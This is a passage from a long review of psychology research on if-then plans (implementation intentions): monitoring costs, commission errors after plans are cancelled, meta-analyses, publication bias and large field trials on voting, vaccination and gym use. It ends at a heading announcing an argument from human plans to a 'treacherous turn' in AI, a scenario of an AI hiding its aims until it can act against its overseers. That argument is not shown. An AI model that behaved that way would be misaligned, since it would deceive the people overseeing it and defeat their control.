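If planning makes a response automatic, planners should need to monitor less for the cue. Cohen and Gollwitzer found this in 2008 with specific words as cues, when people who had said an if-then plan aloud three times slowed down less on the ongoing task than people given ordinary instructions. In other experiments, such as those by Gilbert's and Brewer's teams, planners were not clearly faster or slower than people without a plan.

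Meeks and Marsh (2009), in *Implementation intentions about nonfocal event-based prospective memory tasks*, tested whether this also holds when the cue is nonfocal. They had 311 students tell words from non-words and press the slash key after any cue. For some students the cue was any animal word, for others any word containing "tor", and for the rest the words "deer" and "cow". One group for each cue heard a deliberately casual instruction that began "Oh, by the way". A second group also spent 30 seconds imagining themselves seeing a cue and pressing the key. A third group did this and then said aloud once, "When I see an animal word, then I will press the slash key!", or the equivalent for their own cue.

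With the nonfocal cues, students who had only imagined the response caught about 15 to 20 percentage points more of the cues than those given the casual instruction. They were also 30 to 40 milliseconds slower on the ongoing task, a difference that chance could explain. Students who had also said the sentence caught only another 2 or 3 percentage points more, but they were slower than the casual group by 90 milliseconds in the animal experiment and 110 in the "tor" experiment. The evidence of slowing is weaker in the animal experiment because the overall comparison of the three groups wasn't significant.

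With "deer" and "cow", the plans made no significant difference to speed. They couldn't improve success much either, because all three groups caught nearly every cue.

Meeks and Marsh suggest that planning for a cue that is easy to miss makes the intention seem more important, so people pay more attention to it. Planning would then help partly by increasing monitoring, which is nearly the opposite of what strategic automaticity implies. But the students who slowed down most were hardly more successful than those who had only imagined the response, which suggests that much of their extra effort was wasted. Meeks and Marsh also doubt that planning made particular cue words easier to notice, because people find it very hard to think of words containing "tor" in advance.

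Because every group had an intention, their figures don't strictly measure the slowing caused by monitoring. They show how much slower people were with a plan than with an ordinary instruction. Taken with Cohen and Gollwitzer's result, they suggest that a plan may reduce slowing when the cue is specific and focal, and can increase it when the cue is nonfocal. This would help explain why the meta-analysis that Wieber and colleagues cite found slower ongoing responses with plans overall. A plan to take a pill after finishing breakfast should be among those that cause less slowing, at least for someone who notices when breakfast is over.

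### Heightened activation

An intention may be more readily available in memory than other things a person has learned, even when they aren't monitoring for the cue. Goschke and Kuhl tested this in 1993. Participants memorised descriptions of two simple activities, such as setting a table, and were told which one they would later have to carry out. Before doing so, they took a recognition test that included words from both descriptions. They recognised words from the activity they intended to perform faster than words from the other.

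Goschke and Kuhl concluded that intended actions stay more active in memory than other material, at a level below conscious thought. Psychologists call this the intention superiority effect. Silent rehearsal doesn't seem to fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when Goschke and Kuhl prevented people from rehearsing. Gollwitzer makes a similar claim about the cue in an if-then plan, but Goschke and Kuhl's participants had made no such plan.

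The idea is related to an older, less well-established finding. In a classic experiment, Zeigarnik gave people a series of tasks, interrupted some of them, and found that people later recalled more of the interrupted tasks than the finished ones. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues noted in their 2003 paper *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* that researchers still disagreed about how reliable this effect is. The effect also concerns only what people recall when asked.

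Goschke and Kuhl's result shows that an intention can leave an active trace in memory without continued effort, but not that the trace stays active for days. Two days later, Achtziger's students remembered the details of their plans better than the options they had rejected, but this may be because they learned those details better at the start.

### Seconds and weeks

Experiments on how long intentions last seem to contradict each other. In the 2003 experiment, Einstein's team imitated jobs such as flying a plane, in which people often think of something they can't do yet. Students worked through a series of one-minute tasks, such as sums and trivia questions. If the screen briefly turned red, they had to wait until the current task ended and then press a key. Some forgot within five seconds, especially if they also had to listen for certain digits.

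Students did no worse after waiting 15 or 40 seconds than after waiting five. Interruptions did more harm than longer waits. Among students who weren't also listening for digits, the success rate fell from 90 to 58 per cent when they had to stop for 15 seconds to compare line drawings. Afterwards, all the participants could say what they had been supposed to do. In later experiments, neither rehearsing the intention nor making an if-then plan reduced the forgetting.

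Sheeran and Orbell's plans for taking vitamin pills, by contrast, still helped over a three-week study. But the participants took a pill every day, so they never had to hold the intention for much longer than a day. Each pill was also practice, so by the third week some of them may have been acting partly from habit.

The students who planned when to write their Christmas Eve report are a better example of one long wait, since they made their plans about a week ahead. However, nobody recorded how often they thought about the report in the meantime, so they may have reminded themselves every evening.

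The length of the wait probably matters less than what the person relies on to remember. Einstein's students had already thought of pressing the key and had to keep it in mind while doing something else. The end of a task was also a weak reminder, because the screen turned red in only eight of the 32 tasks, so finishing a task usually didn't call for pressing the key. For the patient, the end of breakfast always means taking the pill, so they can forget about it all night and still remember in the morning. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it fits the finding that waiting 40 seconds was no worse than waiting five.

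Laboratory research provides little evidence about waits of weeks or months. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* acknowledges that the waiting period in such studies is often short compared with real life. Scullin's 12-hour wait is long by those standards, but it is only about as long as the patient's wait between going to bed and finishing a late breakfast.

### When "dormant" is the right word

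A waiting plan can accurately be called dormant if that means the person isn't thinking about it or putting measurable effort into it. The best evidence for dormant plans comes from cases where the cue is focal and the person doesn't expect it soon.

Brain imaging supports the distinction between focal and nonfocal cues. *The Future Orientation of Past Memory* describes an experiment in which McDaniel and others scanned people who were sorting words into categories while remembering to respond to either a particular word or a syllable. Activity at the front of the brain stayed higher throughout the task when the cue was the syllable, but not when it was the word. In 2015, McDaniel and colleagues noted that no other imaging study had compared the two kinds of cue in this way, so the finding needs replication.

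People may have made an effort that the studies failed to detect. With about 35 people in each group, Meeks and Marsh couldn't tell a slowing of 30 to 40 milliseconds from chance, and studies of that size could easily miss a smaller one. The thought probes are useful because they don't depend on speed, and they also showed no sign of the intention before the cue.

Forming an intention changes the person's memory, so the intention is not completely inert while it waits for its cue. The person may recognise material connected with it faster, and the cue can bring it to mind even after they have set it aside for the moment, or sometimes after they have finished with it altogether.

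Someone who expects a nonfocal cue at any moment is keeping the plan active, probably by monitoring for the cue or responding more cautiously, and a careful measurement would show this. If they stop, they will probably miss the cue, as most people did after 500 trials. The plan to speak up "when it is safe" has this problem because ordinary conversation doesn't require anyone to keep judging whether it is safe. A person with this plan would probably have to keep assessing the room or risk letting the moment pass.

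## What happens when a plan is finished or cancelled

If a plan can last all night without the patient's attention, it may also be hard to get rid of. Gollwitzer and his colleagues argue that a plan works only while the person still has the goal it serves, so they would expect a patient who has agreed to stop taking the pill to leave the box alone. Yet memory researchers have found that some people carry out an intention minutes after learning that it is finished.

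### Plans with a weak goal behind them

*The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) examined the worry that people might follow their plans mechanically. For example, someone who had planned to choose a low-fat lunch might choose it even though they cared little about the diet.

In the first of two studies, 85 British students said how many hours they intended to study on their own over the next week. Half of them, picked at random, also decided where and when they would study. A week later, everyone reported how long they had studied. Planning helped students who had intended to study a lot, but it made no reliable difference to those with weak goals.

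This pattern could arise even if plans worked regardless of goals. Sheeran and colleagues measured goal strength by the number of hours, so students with weak goals had probably planned less study, and carrying out a short plan adds little time. A reanalysis in their paper avoids this problem because its only outcome was whether people attended a workplace safety course. Again, planning clearly helped people with strong goals and had no visible effect on those with weak ones.

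The other study tried to activate a goal without people noticing. Students solved visual puzzles after hearing that accuracy mattered most. Some had planned to press the key as quickly as possible once they thought they had the answer, and others had made a plan unrelated to the puzzles. Before starting the puzzles, all of them did a word search, and some students' searches contained words such as "fast" and "rapid". Among students who had seen these words, those with the plan to respond quickly averaged 4.0 seconds per puzzle, compared with 6.6 seconds for those with the unrelated plan. Among students who had seen neutral words, the averages were 5.4 and 6.1 seconds, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

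Sheeran and colleagues conclude that the plan affected speed only when the goal of being fast was active, and that rigid adherence to plans is "not to be feared". The evidence for this is thin, because the study had only 40 students across four groups and could easily have missed a real saving of 0.7 seconds. The results suggest that an active goal makes a plan more effective, but not that a plan has no effect without one.

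Unlike those two studies, a 1994 experiment by Seehausen, Bayer and Gollwitzer tested what happens when people make a plan for a goal and then drop the goal. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe it briefly in *Goal Implementation*. People usually remember the situation named in their plan especially well, but this advantage disappeared when the experimenters told them they no longer needed to reach the goal. Achtziger and colleagues also found that people's memory for their planned cues varied with their commitment to the goal.

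Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer don't say how soon after the cancellation people took the memory test, so the advantage may have vanished at once or faded over hours or days. The test measured whether people remembered the cue, not whether they would still respond to it. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer think people might no longer respond, but they call for more research.

### Pressing a key after the task is over

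*Whoops, I Did It Again* (Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel, 2012) tested whether 73 younger and 72 older adults would still respond to a cue they no longer needed. Participants first pressed the Q key whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer", during an ongoing task. The experimenters then told them that this part was finished and they no longer needed to press Q. After a short break, the participants spent 260 trials telling words from non-words, during which the old cues appeared ten times.

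Pressing Q at this stage was a commission error. It could hardly have been a slip of the finger, because participants had to keep their left hand in their lap and use their right hand for everything, so they had to move it across the keyboard from the number pad to reach Q.

The researchers varied how much the cue stood out by showing it on a coloured or a plain background. They also varied whether the ongoing task was the same in both phases. The table shows the share of old cues that people wrongly responded to.

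| Cue and task | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cue, same task | 2% | 8% |
| Coloured cue, different task | 0% | 6% |
| Coloured cue, same task | 18% | 44% |

Errors were common only when the cue was conspicuous and people were doing the same task as when they had learned to respond to it. An earlier experiment with a less conspicuous cue and a different task had produced no errors. The patient at breakfast is at greater risk of error because the table is the same and the pill box is in plain view.

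Overall, 26 per cent of the older adults and 10 per cent of the younger ones made at least one error. Misunderstanding the instruction to stop doesn't seem to explain the errors. People who made them had spent about as long reading it as people who didn't, and the main differences remained when the researchers excluded anyone who reported possible confusion. One older participant called pressing the key "a conditioned response" and asked whether the experimenter had heard them say "whoops". Another, who made no errors, wrote that they had to stop themselves from pressing Q.

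### What an if-then plan adds

In *Strengthening encoding via implementation intention formation increases prospective memory commission errors*, Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel (2013) tested whether planning made errors more likely. They repeated the riskiest condition, which used a coloured cue and the same task throughout, with 63 younger and 47 older adults. Half made an if-then plan the way McDaniel and Scullin's students had. The other half only wrote down the cue words and the key, then pictured themselves doing the ongoing task.

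After the experimenters told everyone to stop, planners were about twice as likely as the others to press the key at least once. The increase was similar in both age groups. Planners had not had more practice at pressing the key, since both groups had responded to nearly all the cues in the active phase.

Nine of the 55 planners described their errors as automatic, compared with one of the 55 people without a plan. One planner said that pressing the key "was closer to a reflex". Bugg and colleagues treat these comments with caution because people made them after learning that they should not have pressed the key, and may have been looking for an explanation. Another reason for caution is that people who described their errors as automatic made an average of 6.8 errors on the ten old cues. People usually notice a slip and correct it, so some of these participants may have drifted back into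 doing the old task.

Guo and colleagues tested whether planning also leads to more errors when people are busier. They asked 58 students to compare letters in a sequence and to press the space bar when they saw either of two particular letters. Students compared neighbouring letters in the easier version and letters two places apart in the harder one.

| Task and measure | Ordinary instruction | If-then plan |
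|---|---|---|
| Easier: correct responses in the active phase | 73% | 86% |
| Easier: errors after the active phase | 6% | 25% |
| Harder: correct responses in the active phase | 56% | 53% |
| Harder: errors after the active phase | 28% | 25% |

Planning led to more errors only in the easier task, where it had also helped students remember to respond. This fits the idea that the same link between cue and response produced both results. However, students without a plan made far more errors in the harder task than in the easier one, perhaps because they had less attention left to hold back the old response. This high error rate would have made any further effect of planning harder to see.

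Planners also took about 80 milliseconds longer than the others to judge the old cue letters in the easier task, and about 60 milliseconds longer in the harder one. They were no slower on the rest of the trials. The old letters therefore seem to have caused a brief conflict, which planners usually resolved correctly.

Guo and colleagues told all the students at the outset that they would have to press the space bar only in the first phase, but many still made errors.

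### Why people respond to old cues

A person who has stopped a task might press the key because they are still watching for the cue. Scullin and Bugg tested this in *Failing to Forget* with a control group of 33 students who had never had to remember to press the key. Another 70 students did the active phase and then heard that it was over. This time, the old cue appeared only once, on either the 40th trial or the 258th, near the end.

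About a quarter of these students pressed the key. Just before the early cue, the students had been doing the ongoing task about as fast as the control group, and those who pressed the key had been no slower than those who didn't. They showed no sign of monitoring, so the cue probably triggered spontaneous retrieval of the intention. Most of them also said that they had rarely thought about the key after the active phase.

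A person who retrieves an old intention can still hold back the response. Scullin and colleagues propose that commission errors happen when people fail to do so. In their experiment, older adults who made these errors had done worse than the others on tests of this kind of control. One was the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "blue" printed in green and have to name the ink colour instead of reading the word.

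Their proposal would also explain why a conspicuous cue and a familiar task matter. Both make the cue more likely to bring the old response to mind, which the person then has to suppress. A strong link between the cue and the response, formed by an if-then plan, could have the same effect.

Tiredness may make suppression harder. In the experiment with a single old cue, students who pressed the key at the late cue were by then taking 468 milliseconds longer over each decision than the control group. They had not been slower at the beginning, which counts against the idea that they had been monitoring all along. Scullin and Bugg suggest that they were tired. But there were only eight of these students, and nobody measured their tiredness separately, so they might have been bored or inattentive instead.

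The evidence that errors come from a failure to suppress the response is also mixed. *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Schaper and Grundgeiger in which people made just as many errors when they had extra time to suppress the response after seeing a cancelled cue. Schaper and Grundgeiger suggest that the old cue may instead lead people to form the intention again by mistake.

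Möschl and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and found that the method strongly affected the results. Early researchers used Goschke and Kuhl's method, but tested people after they had performed one of the two activities, such as setting a table. People were often no faster, and sometimes slower, at recognising words from that activity than from the other one. This suggested that the mind switches off an intention, or even suppresses it, once the person has carried it out. Studies that showed people the exact cue they had previously responded to have mostly found signs that the intention stays active, such as slower responses and commission errors.

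The two sets of results may be compatible, because words about table-setting test how easily the content of an intention comes to mind, while an old cue tests whether it still triggers the response. A person might think less about a finished task and still react to its cue. However, most of the studies had only 9 to 40 people per group, so their estimates of error rates are imprecise.

### What removes a plan

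#### Carrying it out

Bugg and Scullin (2013), in *Controlling Intentions*, found that people had more trouble dropping an intention they had never acted on than one they had already carried out. They asked 53 students to press Q at certain words, but only half of the students saw any of those words while the task was active. After the experimenters said the task was finished, 56 per cent of the students who had never had a chance to press Q did so by mistake. None of the students who had pressed it before made this error. When Bugg and Scullin repeated the experiment, the figures were 46 per cent and zero. The results are surprising because pressing a key at a cue should strengthen the link between them, which might be expected to make the intention harder to drop.

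They then gave another 40 students two cue words but showed them only one in the active phase. Afterwards, 10 per cent wrongly responded if the first old cue they met was the word they had already responded to, and 35 per cent if it was the other word. The difference just missed significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that people deactivate an intention separately for each cue.

One explanation is that people who have acted on an intention remember doing so, and can attach a "stop" label to that memory when they hear that the task is over. Another is that using a link makes it temporarily unstable, so the instruction to stop can weaken it. An older idea, from Zeigarnik's work on interrupted tasks, is that an unfinished task leaves a tension that completing it relieves. This idea fits the last experiment less well, because many students still responded to the word they hadn't seen before,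 even though all of them had carried out the intention at least once.

The wording of the instruction may also have helped. In the experiment with a single old cue, the experimenters told students only that they no longer needed to press the key, and about a quarter of them pressed it anyway. This time, the experimenters added that the task "should not be performed again". But the stronger wording can't be the whole explanation, because the students who had never acted on the intention read it too.

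How often people have carried out a plan may affect how easily they can stop. Bugg and Scullin describe an experiment by Pink and Dodson in which people responded to a cue either once or ten times before they had to stop. Distraction increased errors only among those who had responded ten times. A patient who has to stop taking a pill after a year of taking it every morning may therefore have to overcome a habit as well as a leftover plan.

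#### Cancelling it

In their second experiment, Bugg and Scullin also cancelled the intention of 20 students just before the active phase. These students then did the ongoing task faster than students who still expected to see the cues, which suggests they had stopped monitoring for them. But 40 per cent of the students whose intention was cancelled later pressed Q when the words appeared, so the link between the words and the key press seems to have remained.

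This result doesn't directly contradict Seehausen's experiment, which measured how well people remembered the cue after losing the goal. It does show that people can respond to a cue shortly after accepting that they shouldn't. (The students in these experiments had ordinary instructions, which most of them had written down three times, rather than if-then plans. No experiment described here has tested if-then plans that people cancelled before ever using them.)

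#### Replacing it with another plan

The patient might try to overwrite the old plan by deciding, "When I finish breakfast, I will make a cup of tea." Bugg and colleagues asked whether a new response to the same cue would prevent errors, but they did not test it. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer's review offers some indirect support. In a study by Holland and colleagues, people planned to recycle waste they usually threw away, and they were still recycling it two months later. The support is indirect because the plan replaced a habit rather than an earlier plan.

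An old cue can interfere more when people have a new intention for a different cue. *The failure of deactivating intentions* introduced a method in which people learn a new cue in each block of trials while the previous one occasionally reappears. Bugg and colleagues report that people in this kind of experiment made more errors when they were watching for a new, similar cue. *Intention deactivation* found that old cues interfered less if the new ones were of a different kind, such as words instead of symbols. But Möschl and colleagues point out that people were still more affected by the old cue when they had a very different new intention than when they had none.

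Möschl and colleagues suggest that someone watching for one reminder becomes more ready to treat anything unusual as a reminder. If they are right, a patient who has just started a different medicine at lunch might be more likely to reach for the old pill box at breakfast.

#### Letting time pass

*The role of temporal delay and repeated prospective memory cue exposure* summarises earlier studies in which the effects of old cues declined over time. The link between cue and action may fade, or people may learn to ignore the cue after repeatedly meeting it without acting on it. The experiment with a single old cue helps to separate these explanations, because nobody saw the cue between the instruction to stop and the test. Errors were about as common when the cue came late (22 per cent) as when it came early (29 per cent), so a few more minutes without the cue made little difference. However,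 the groups were too small to rule out a modest decline.

In *What happens to deferred intentions in the brain?* (Medical Xpress, 2020), a university press release, Möschl says that deactivating an intention is sometimes gradual, with some links dissolving "step by step". Experiments lasting less than an hour or so can't show how long this takes. If it depends on meeting the cue without responding, a patient who has stopped taking a pill at breakfast may need several breakfasts without one before the link between the two dissolves, and a week in hospital with a different routine might not weaken it.

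### Plans and leftover links

Once the patient accepts that they should stop taking the pill, they no longer have a plan to take it, at least in the sense in which a plan serves a goal. An association between the end of breakfast and the pill box may remain. It might still make them reach for the box, but it wouldn't lead them to buy more pills or to find another time to take one if they skipped breakfast, as a real plan would.

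So not all commission errors are evidence of leftover links. Some people in these experiments said they pressed the key because they were unsure whether the task was over, or because it was "better safe than sorry". They were still trying to do what the experimenter wanted, so pressing the key served a goal. The person who said "whoops" is a much better example of a response without a goal. The error rates include both kinds of error, so they probably overstate how often a link alone produces an action.

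People can also persist with a plan because they haven't noticed that it serves their goal badly. In an experiment that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, people had to find the shortest route through a series of mazes, and some planned to press a button quickly whenever a green arrow appeared. The arrow was supposed to mark a shortcut, but it was right only 30 per cent of the time. Planners were slower than others to give up on the arrow when they had to judge for themselves how well it was working. This difference disappeared when the experimenter told them that they were failing. These people still had their goal, and feedback was enough to change what they did. Being told to stop may not be enough for someone with a leftover link, because they already know that they should.

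The length of the action probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two lines of research. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, so a person may finish before remembering that the task is over. Studying for an evening or attending a safety course takes many separate steps, and someone who doesn't care about the goal has plenty of chances to stop. Taking a pill falls in between. A patient may reach for the box because the old cue still prompts the action, but may still remember what the doctor said before swallowing the pill.

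## How much if-then plans change behaviour

The experiments described so far mostly test how if-then plans work, and many of them had fewer than a hundred participants. To measure how much these plans change behaviour, researchers either pool many studies in a meta-analysis or run a single trial with hundreds or thousands of people. The effects in three well-known large trials were smaller than the early meta-analyses would suggest.

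### Estimates from pooled studies

Meta-analyses of planning usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 independent tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average d of 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, a typical planner then does better than 74 per cent of people without a plan, compared with 50 per cent if planning made no difference.

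The estimated effect fell as the evidence grew. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests and found average effects (d) between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions* gives the paper's average effect as 0.27 for behaviour and 0.36 across all the tests, which also measured thoughts and feelings. With a d of 0.27, a typical person with a plan does better than 61 per cent of people without one.

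Results also differ between groups of people. *Does Forming Implementation Intentions Help People with Mental Health Problems* (Toli, Webb and Hardy, 2015) found an average effect size of 0.99 across 28 studies, after leaving out one with an even larger effect. The studies were small, with 1,636 participants in total, or about 58 per study.

*The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* (Koo, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues that found if-then plans improved performance on prospective memory tasks, with effect sizes of 0.45 in young adults and 0.68 in older adults. Koo and colleagues' own experiment with 107 people found no significant benefit overall. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated the effect because the instructions for planners and controls often differed in more than the plan.

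The largest collection of health trials found fairly modest effects. Crawshaw, Squires and colleagues, in *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change*, pooled 266 randomised trials with 369,930 people. Plans for carrying out an action had an effect of 0.37 within the first month, and plans for coping with obstacles had an effect of 0.19. These figures come from self-reports. Objective measurements gave similar results, though fewer trials had them, so exaggerated self-reports probably don't explain the whole benefit.

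A modest effect size can still matter in practice. In *Beyond planning* (2019), a meta-analysis of 12 studies of smokers, 10.7 per cent of those who made if-then plans quit, compared with 5.8 per cent of controls.

### Publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find a clear effect, and researchers often don't write up the others. A small study that happens to overestimate the benefit of planning is therefore more likely to end up in a meta-analysis than one that happens to underestimate it, which makes the average estimate too high.

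In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran checked for publication bias by comparing published with unpublished studies. The average effects were nearly identical, at 0.65 and 0.67, according to *Implementation Intentions*, a guide by the behavioural designer Yu-kai Chou. The check was weak because it could include only the unpublished studies that the researchers had found.

Sheeran and colleagues saw strong signs of this bias in their larger set of studies, and they tried two corrections. The trim-and-fill method, which adds imaginary studies to balance small ones with unusually large effects, only reduced the overall average from 0.36 to 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines several models of how bias might have arisen, reduced it to 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.22. Both methods still found a benefit, but trim-and-fill often corrects too little when journals favour statistically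 significant results, so the true average may well be closer to the lower figure.

Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, had the same difficulty. They pooled 52 effects from studies of 12,957 children and found an average of 0.31, using a version of d adjusted for small samples. They then tried several corrections:

- PET-PEESE fits a line relating each study's result to its precision and uses the line to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave 0.15.
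- A selection model estimates how likely non-significant results are to reach print. It gave 0.38 and found no clear sign that journals had filtered them out.

These answers differ partly because small studies can find large effects for more than one reason. Some may have been published because they happened to find a large effect, but researchers who see only a few children may also take more care that each one learns the plan. PET-PEESE treats both kinds of study as evidence of bias.

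A few extreme results also raised the average considerably. One study of children found an effect of 2.85, about nine times the average, and without this and the other outliers the average fell to 0.18. Poor methods don't seem to be the main reason for the higher figure, though. When Breitwieser and Reinelt left out the 23 effects they judged most at risk of bias, the average rose to 0.47.

### Which plans work better

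Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had an if-then format, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. Chou's guide gives average effects of 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for simple schedules. The average was 0.45 for plans rehearsed at least once and 0.33 for the rest. Plans built around cues that people had chosen themselves worked no better than other plans.

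The result for motivation agrees with the earlier evidence that plans do little for people with weak goals. The results for format and rehearsal fit Gollwitzer's idea of a link between cue and response, but they come from comparing studies that can differ in many other ways. For example, researchers who have people rehearse an if-then sentence may also be more likely to test them in a laboratory on the same day. When McDaniel and Scullin randomly assigned people to say an if-then sentence, saying it added nothing for those who had already practised connecting the cue with the response.

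Among children, age was the clearest moderator. The effect shrank by about 0.05 for each additional year in the average age of a study's participants. Breitwieser and Reinelt suggest that plans help most when people have limited self-control, and the results for patients with frontal-lobe damage also fit this pattern.

### Three large trials

Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, tested planning before the 2008 Democratic presidential primary in Pennsylvania. From 287,228 registered Democrats, they assigned 19,411 to each of three telephone calls, made in the three days before the vote, and did not call the rest. In the first call, callers reminded people about the election and their duty to vote. In the second, they also asked whether people intended to vote. In the third, the planning call, they went on to ask when people would vote, where they would set out from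 and what they would be doing just before. The researchers then used official records to see who had voted.

*Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial in which 3,272 employees received a mailing about flu vaccination. Some versions prompted them to write down the date they would get the vaccine, and others prompted them to write down both a date and a time.

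Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, studied 877 members of a private gym. Half filled in a grid with the days and hours they planned to exercise over the next two weeks. The others filled in a similar grid for the previous two weeks from memory. The researchers then counted visits using the gym's check-in records.

| Trial and comparison | Without planning prompt | With planning prompt | Difference |
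|---|---|---|---|
| Nickerson and Rogers: planning call or no call | 42.9% voted | 43.8% voted | +0.9 percentage points |
| Milkman and colleagues: date only | 33.1% vaccinated | 34.6% vaccinated | +1.5 points, not significant |
| Milkman and colleagues: date and time | 33.1% vaccinated | 37.3% vaccinated | +4.2 points |
| Carrera and colleagues: two weeks at the gym | 2.6 visits | 2.3 visits | −0.3 visits, not significant |

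The voting figure covers everyone assigned to the planning call, but callers reached only 23 per cent of them. Nickerson and Rogers estimate that the call raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among those reached, which is the figure people usually quote. The estimate assumes that the call made no difference to people who never received it.

Even so, the trial is only weak evidence that the plan itself made the difference. The call that asked about people's intentions, but not their plans, raised turnout by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The questions about a plan therefore added only about 0.4 points across everyone assigned to the call. Even with almost 20,000 people in each group, this difference was too small to distinguish from no effect.

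The result also has little support from other studies of voting plans. *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* describes it as "largely unreplicated", and *2018 Ballotready "make a plan to vote" impact analysis* says that similar interventions failed to reproduce it.

The vaccination trial is easier to interpret because the control group also received a mailing. A standard formula converts a difference in percentages into d, so the result can be compared with the meta-analyses. A d of 0.65 would have raised the vaccination rate from 33 per cent to about 62 per cent, and a d of 0.27 to about 45 per cent. The actual rate of 37 per cent corresponds to a d of about 0.1, much closer to the bias-corrected average of 0.15, which would have raised the rate to about 39 per cent.

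The gym result is lower still. After adjusting for differences such as earlier attendance, Carrera and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 2 per cent, or about one extra visit for every 20 members. The standard deviation was about three visits over two weeks, so even a d of 0.15 would have meant nearly half an extra visit per member.

### Possible reasons for the smaller effects

Using official records instead of people's own reports doesn't by itself explain the smaller effects. In a study from 2000, Sheeran and Orbell asked some women at a rural English medical practice to decide when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. According to the glossary entry, medical records showed that 92 per cent of these women attended, compared with 69 per cent of the others. But the study included only 114 women, both groups were already highly motivated, and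 only half of those sent questionnaires had returned them.

#### Weak goals

Motivation could explain some of the contrast with the voting trial. Nickerson and Rogers excluded people who often voted in primaries, so some of those they called may not have cared much about this one. Motivation is a less convincing explanation for the gym result. About 60 per cent of the members agreed at least somewhat that they exercised less than they would like because they didn't set aside time, and just over half thought planning ahead would or might help. Planning did not increase visits even among these members, although thinking planning is useful is not quite the same as having a strong goal.

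#### Vague cues

All three trials relied partly on times, which people can easily miss unless they look at a clock. The planning call also asked what people would be doing just before they voted, and the end of an activity is easier to notice. The flu trial is weak evidence that a specific cue matters. Only the prompt for both a date and a time had a significant effect, but the two prompts differed by just 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a trial of this size.

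#### Prompts that are too slight

Participants in laboratory studies often say a plan aloud several times and picture themselves carrying it out. The voters answered three questions by phone, and some employees may never have written anything on the mailing. More thorough planning might have helped them.

Thorough planning doesn't always work, even in the laboratory. In *The Best Laid Plans*, Sas, Hamilton and Hagger (2022) gave 142 students a version of Brandstätter's task with numbers and letters. Planners recited ten times a plan to respond faster to the number 5, while controls wrote the number down five times. Planning had no significant effect on reaction times. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance but recruited fewer than the 200 students they intended.

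The gym members also took planning seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to attend on days they had planned to go as on other days. They may have chosen days when they were likely to go anyway.

#### Controls who plan anyway

A planning prompt can't add much if people in the control group make similar plans on their own. In the voting trial, the planning call raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points in households with one eligible voter, but had no significant effect in households with two or three. People in one-voter households were also more likely to answer "do not know" when asked about their plans. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters talk about the election and work out when to vote.

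That explanation is plausible, but the researchers hadn't predicted the difference, and the two kinds of household differed in other ways. Other studies give it little support. Gym members who didn't usually schedule their visits gained nothing from the prompt. Sas and colleagues found no sign that planning helped students more if they were less inclined to plan in daily life, but the plans in that experiment had no clear effect on anyone, so it was a poor test of who benefits most.

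#### Actions that people can put off

The contrast between vaccination and exercise may depend on how many chances people have to act. Carrera and colleagues point out that Milkman's prompts worked at sites that offered the vaccine on only one day, but not at sites that offered it on several. Exercise is more like the second case, because someone who misses a gym session can go the next day.

People who plan repeated exercise also have to decide how often to go, and the gym members planned far too many visits, an average of 7.0 when they made only 2.3. Falling behind may have discouraged them, or they may never have taken all seven visits seriously. Carrera and colleagues contrast this with taking a daily vitamin pill, where people don't have to decide how often to act. This difference would help explain why plans worked for Sheeran and Orbell's vitamin takers, who also had to repeat an action.

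#### Selective publication

Selective publication probably explains much of why the early estimate of 0.65 was so much higher than the effects in these trials. The estimate fell when the same research group added hundreds more tests, and one correction for bias brought it close to the result for flu vaccination. But selective publication can't explain why planning helped with vaccination and not with exercise. The number of opportunities seems to be the best explanation so far for that difference, although no trial described here randomly varied it.

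### What average effects say about the mechanism

A meta-analysis can show that asking people to plan improves results on average, but not why. If a trial finds that planners take more of their pills, the cue might have triggered the action or only reminded them to act. They might also have benefited from choosing a convenient time, or felt obliged to do what they told the researcher. Any of these would raise the average, so researchers need experiments that vary one step at a time to separate them, such as those with a second task or a hidden cue.

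An average effect also doesn't show who benefited. The prompt for a date and time raised vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, so it may have changed what about four people in every hundred did. Most of the others would have done the same thing without it. A small average effect could come from a strong link between cue and response in a few people, or from a slightly better chance of remembering in many.

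The trials show that people often don't carry out the plans they make. Gym members made at most a third of their planned visits. Forgetting probably isn't the main reason, because even members who used online calendars, which can send reminders, did not clearly benefit. Many members may have remembered the plan and decided to do something else.

A plan could also have changed when people visited without changing how often. Carrera and colleagues suggest that planning to exercise at one time may make people less likely to exercise at another. In the Christmas experiment, too, planning mainly affected when people wrote their reports.

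## The argument from human plans to a treacherous turn in AI

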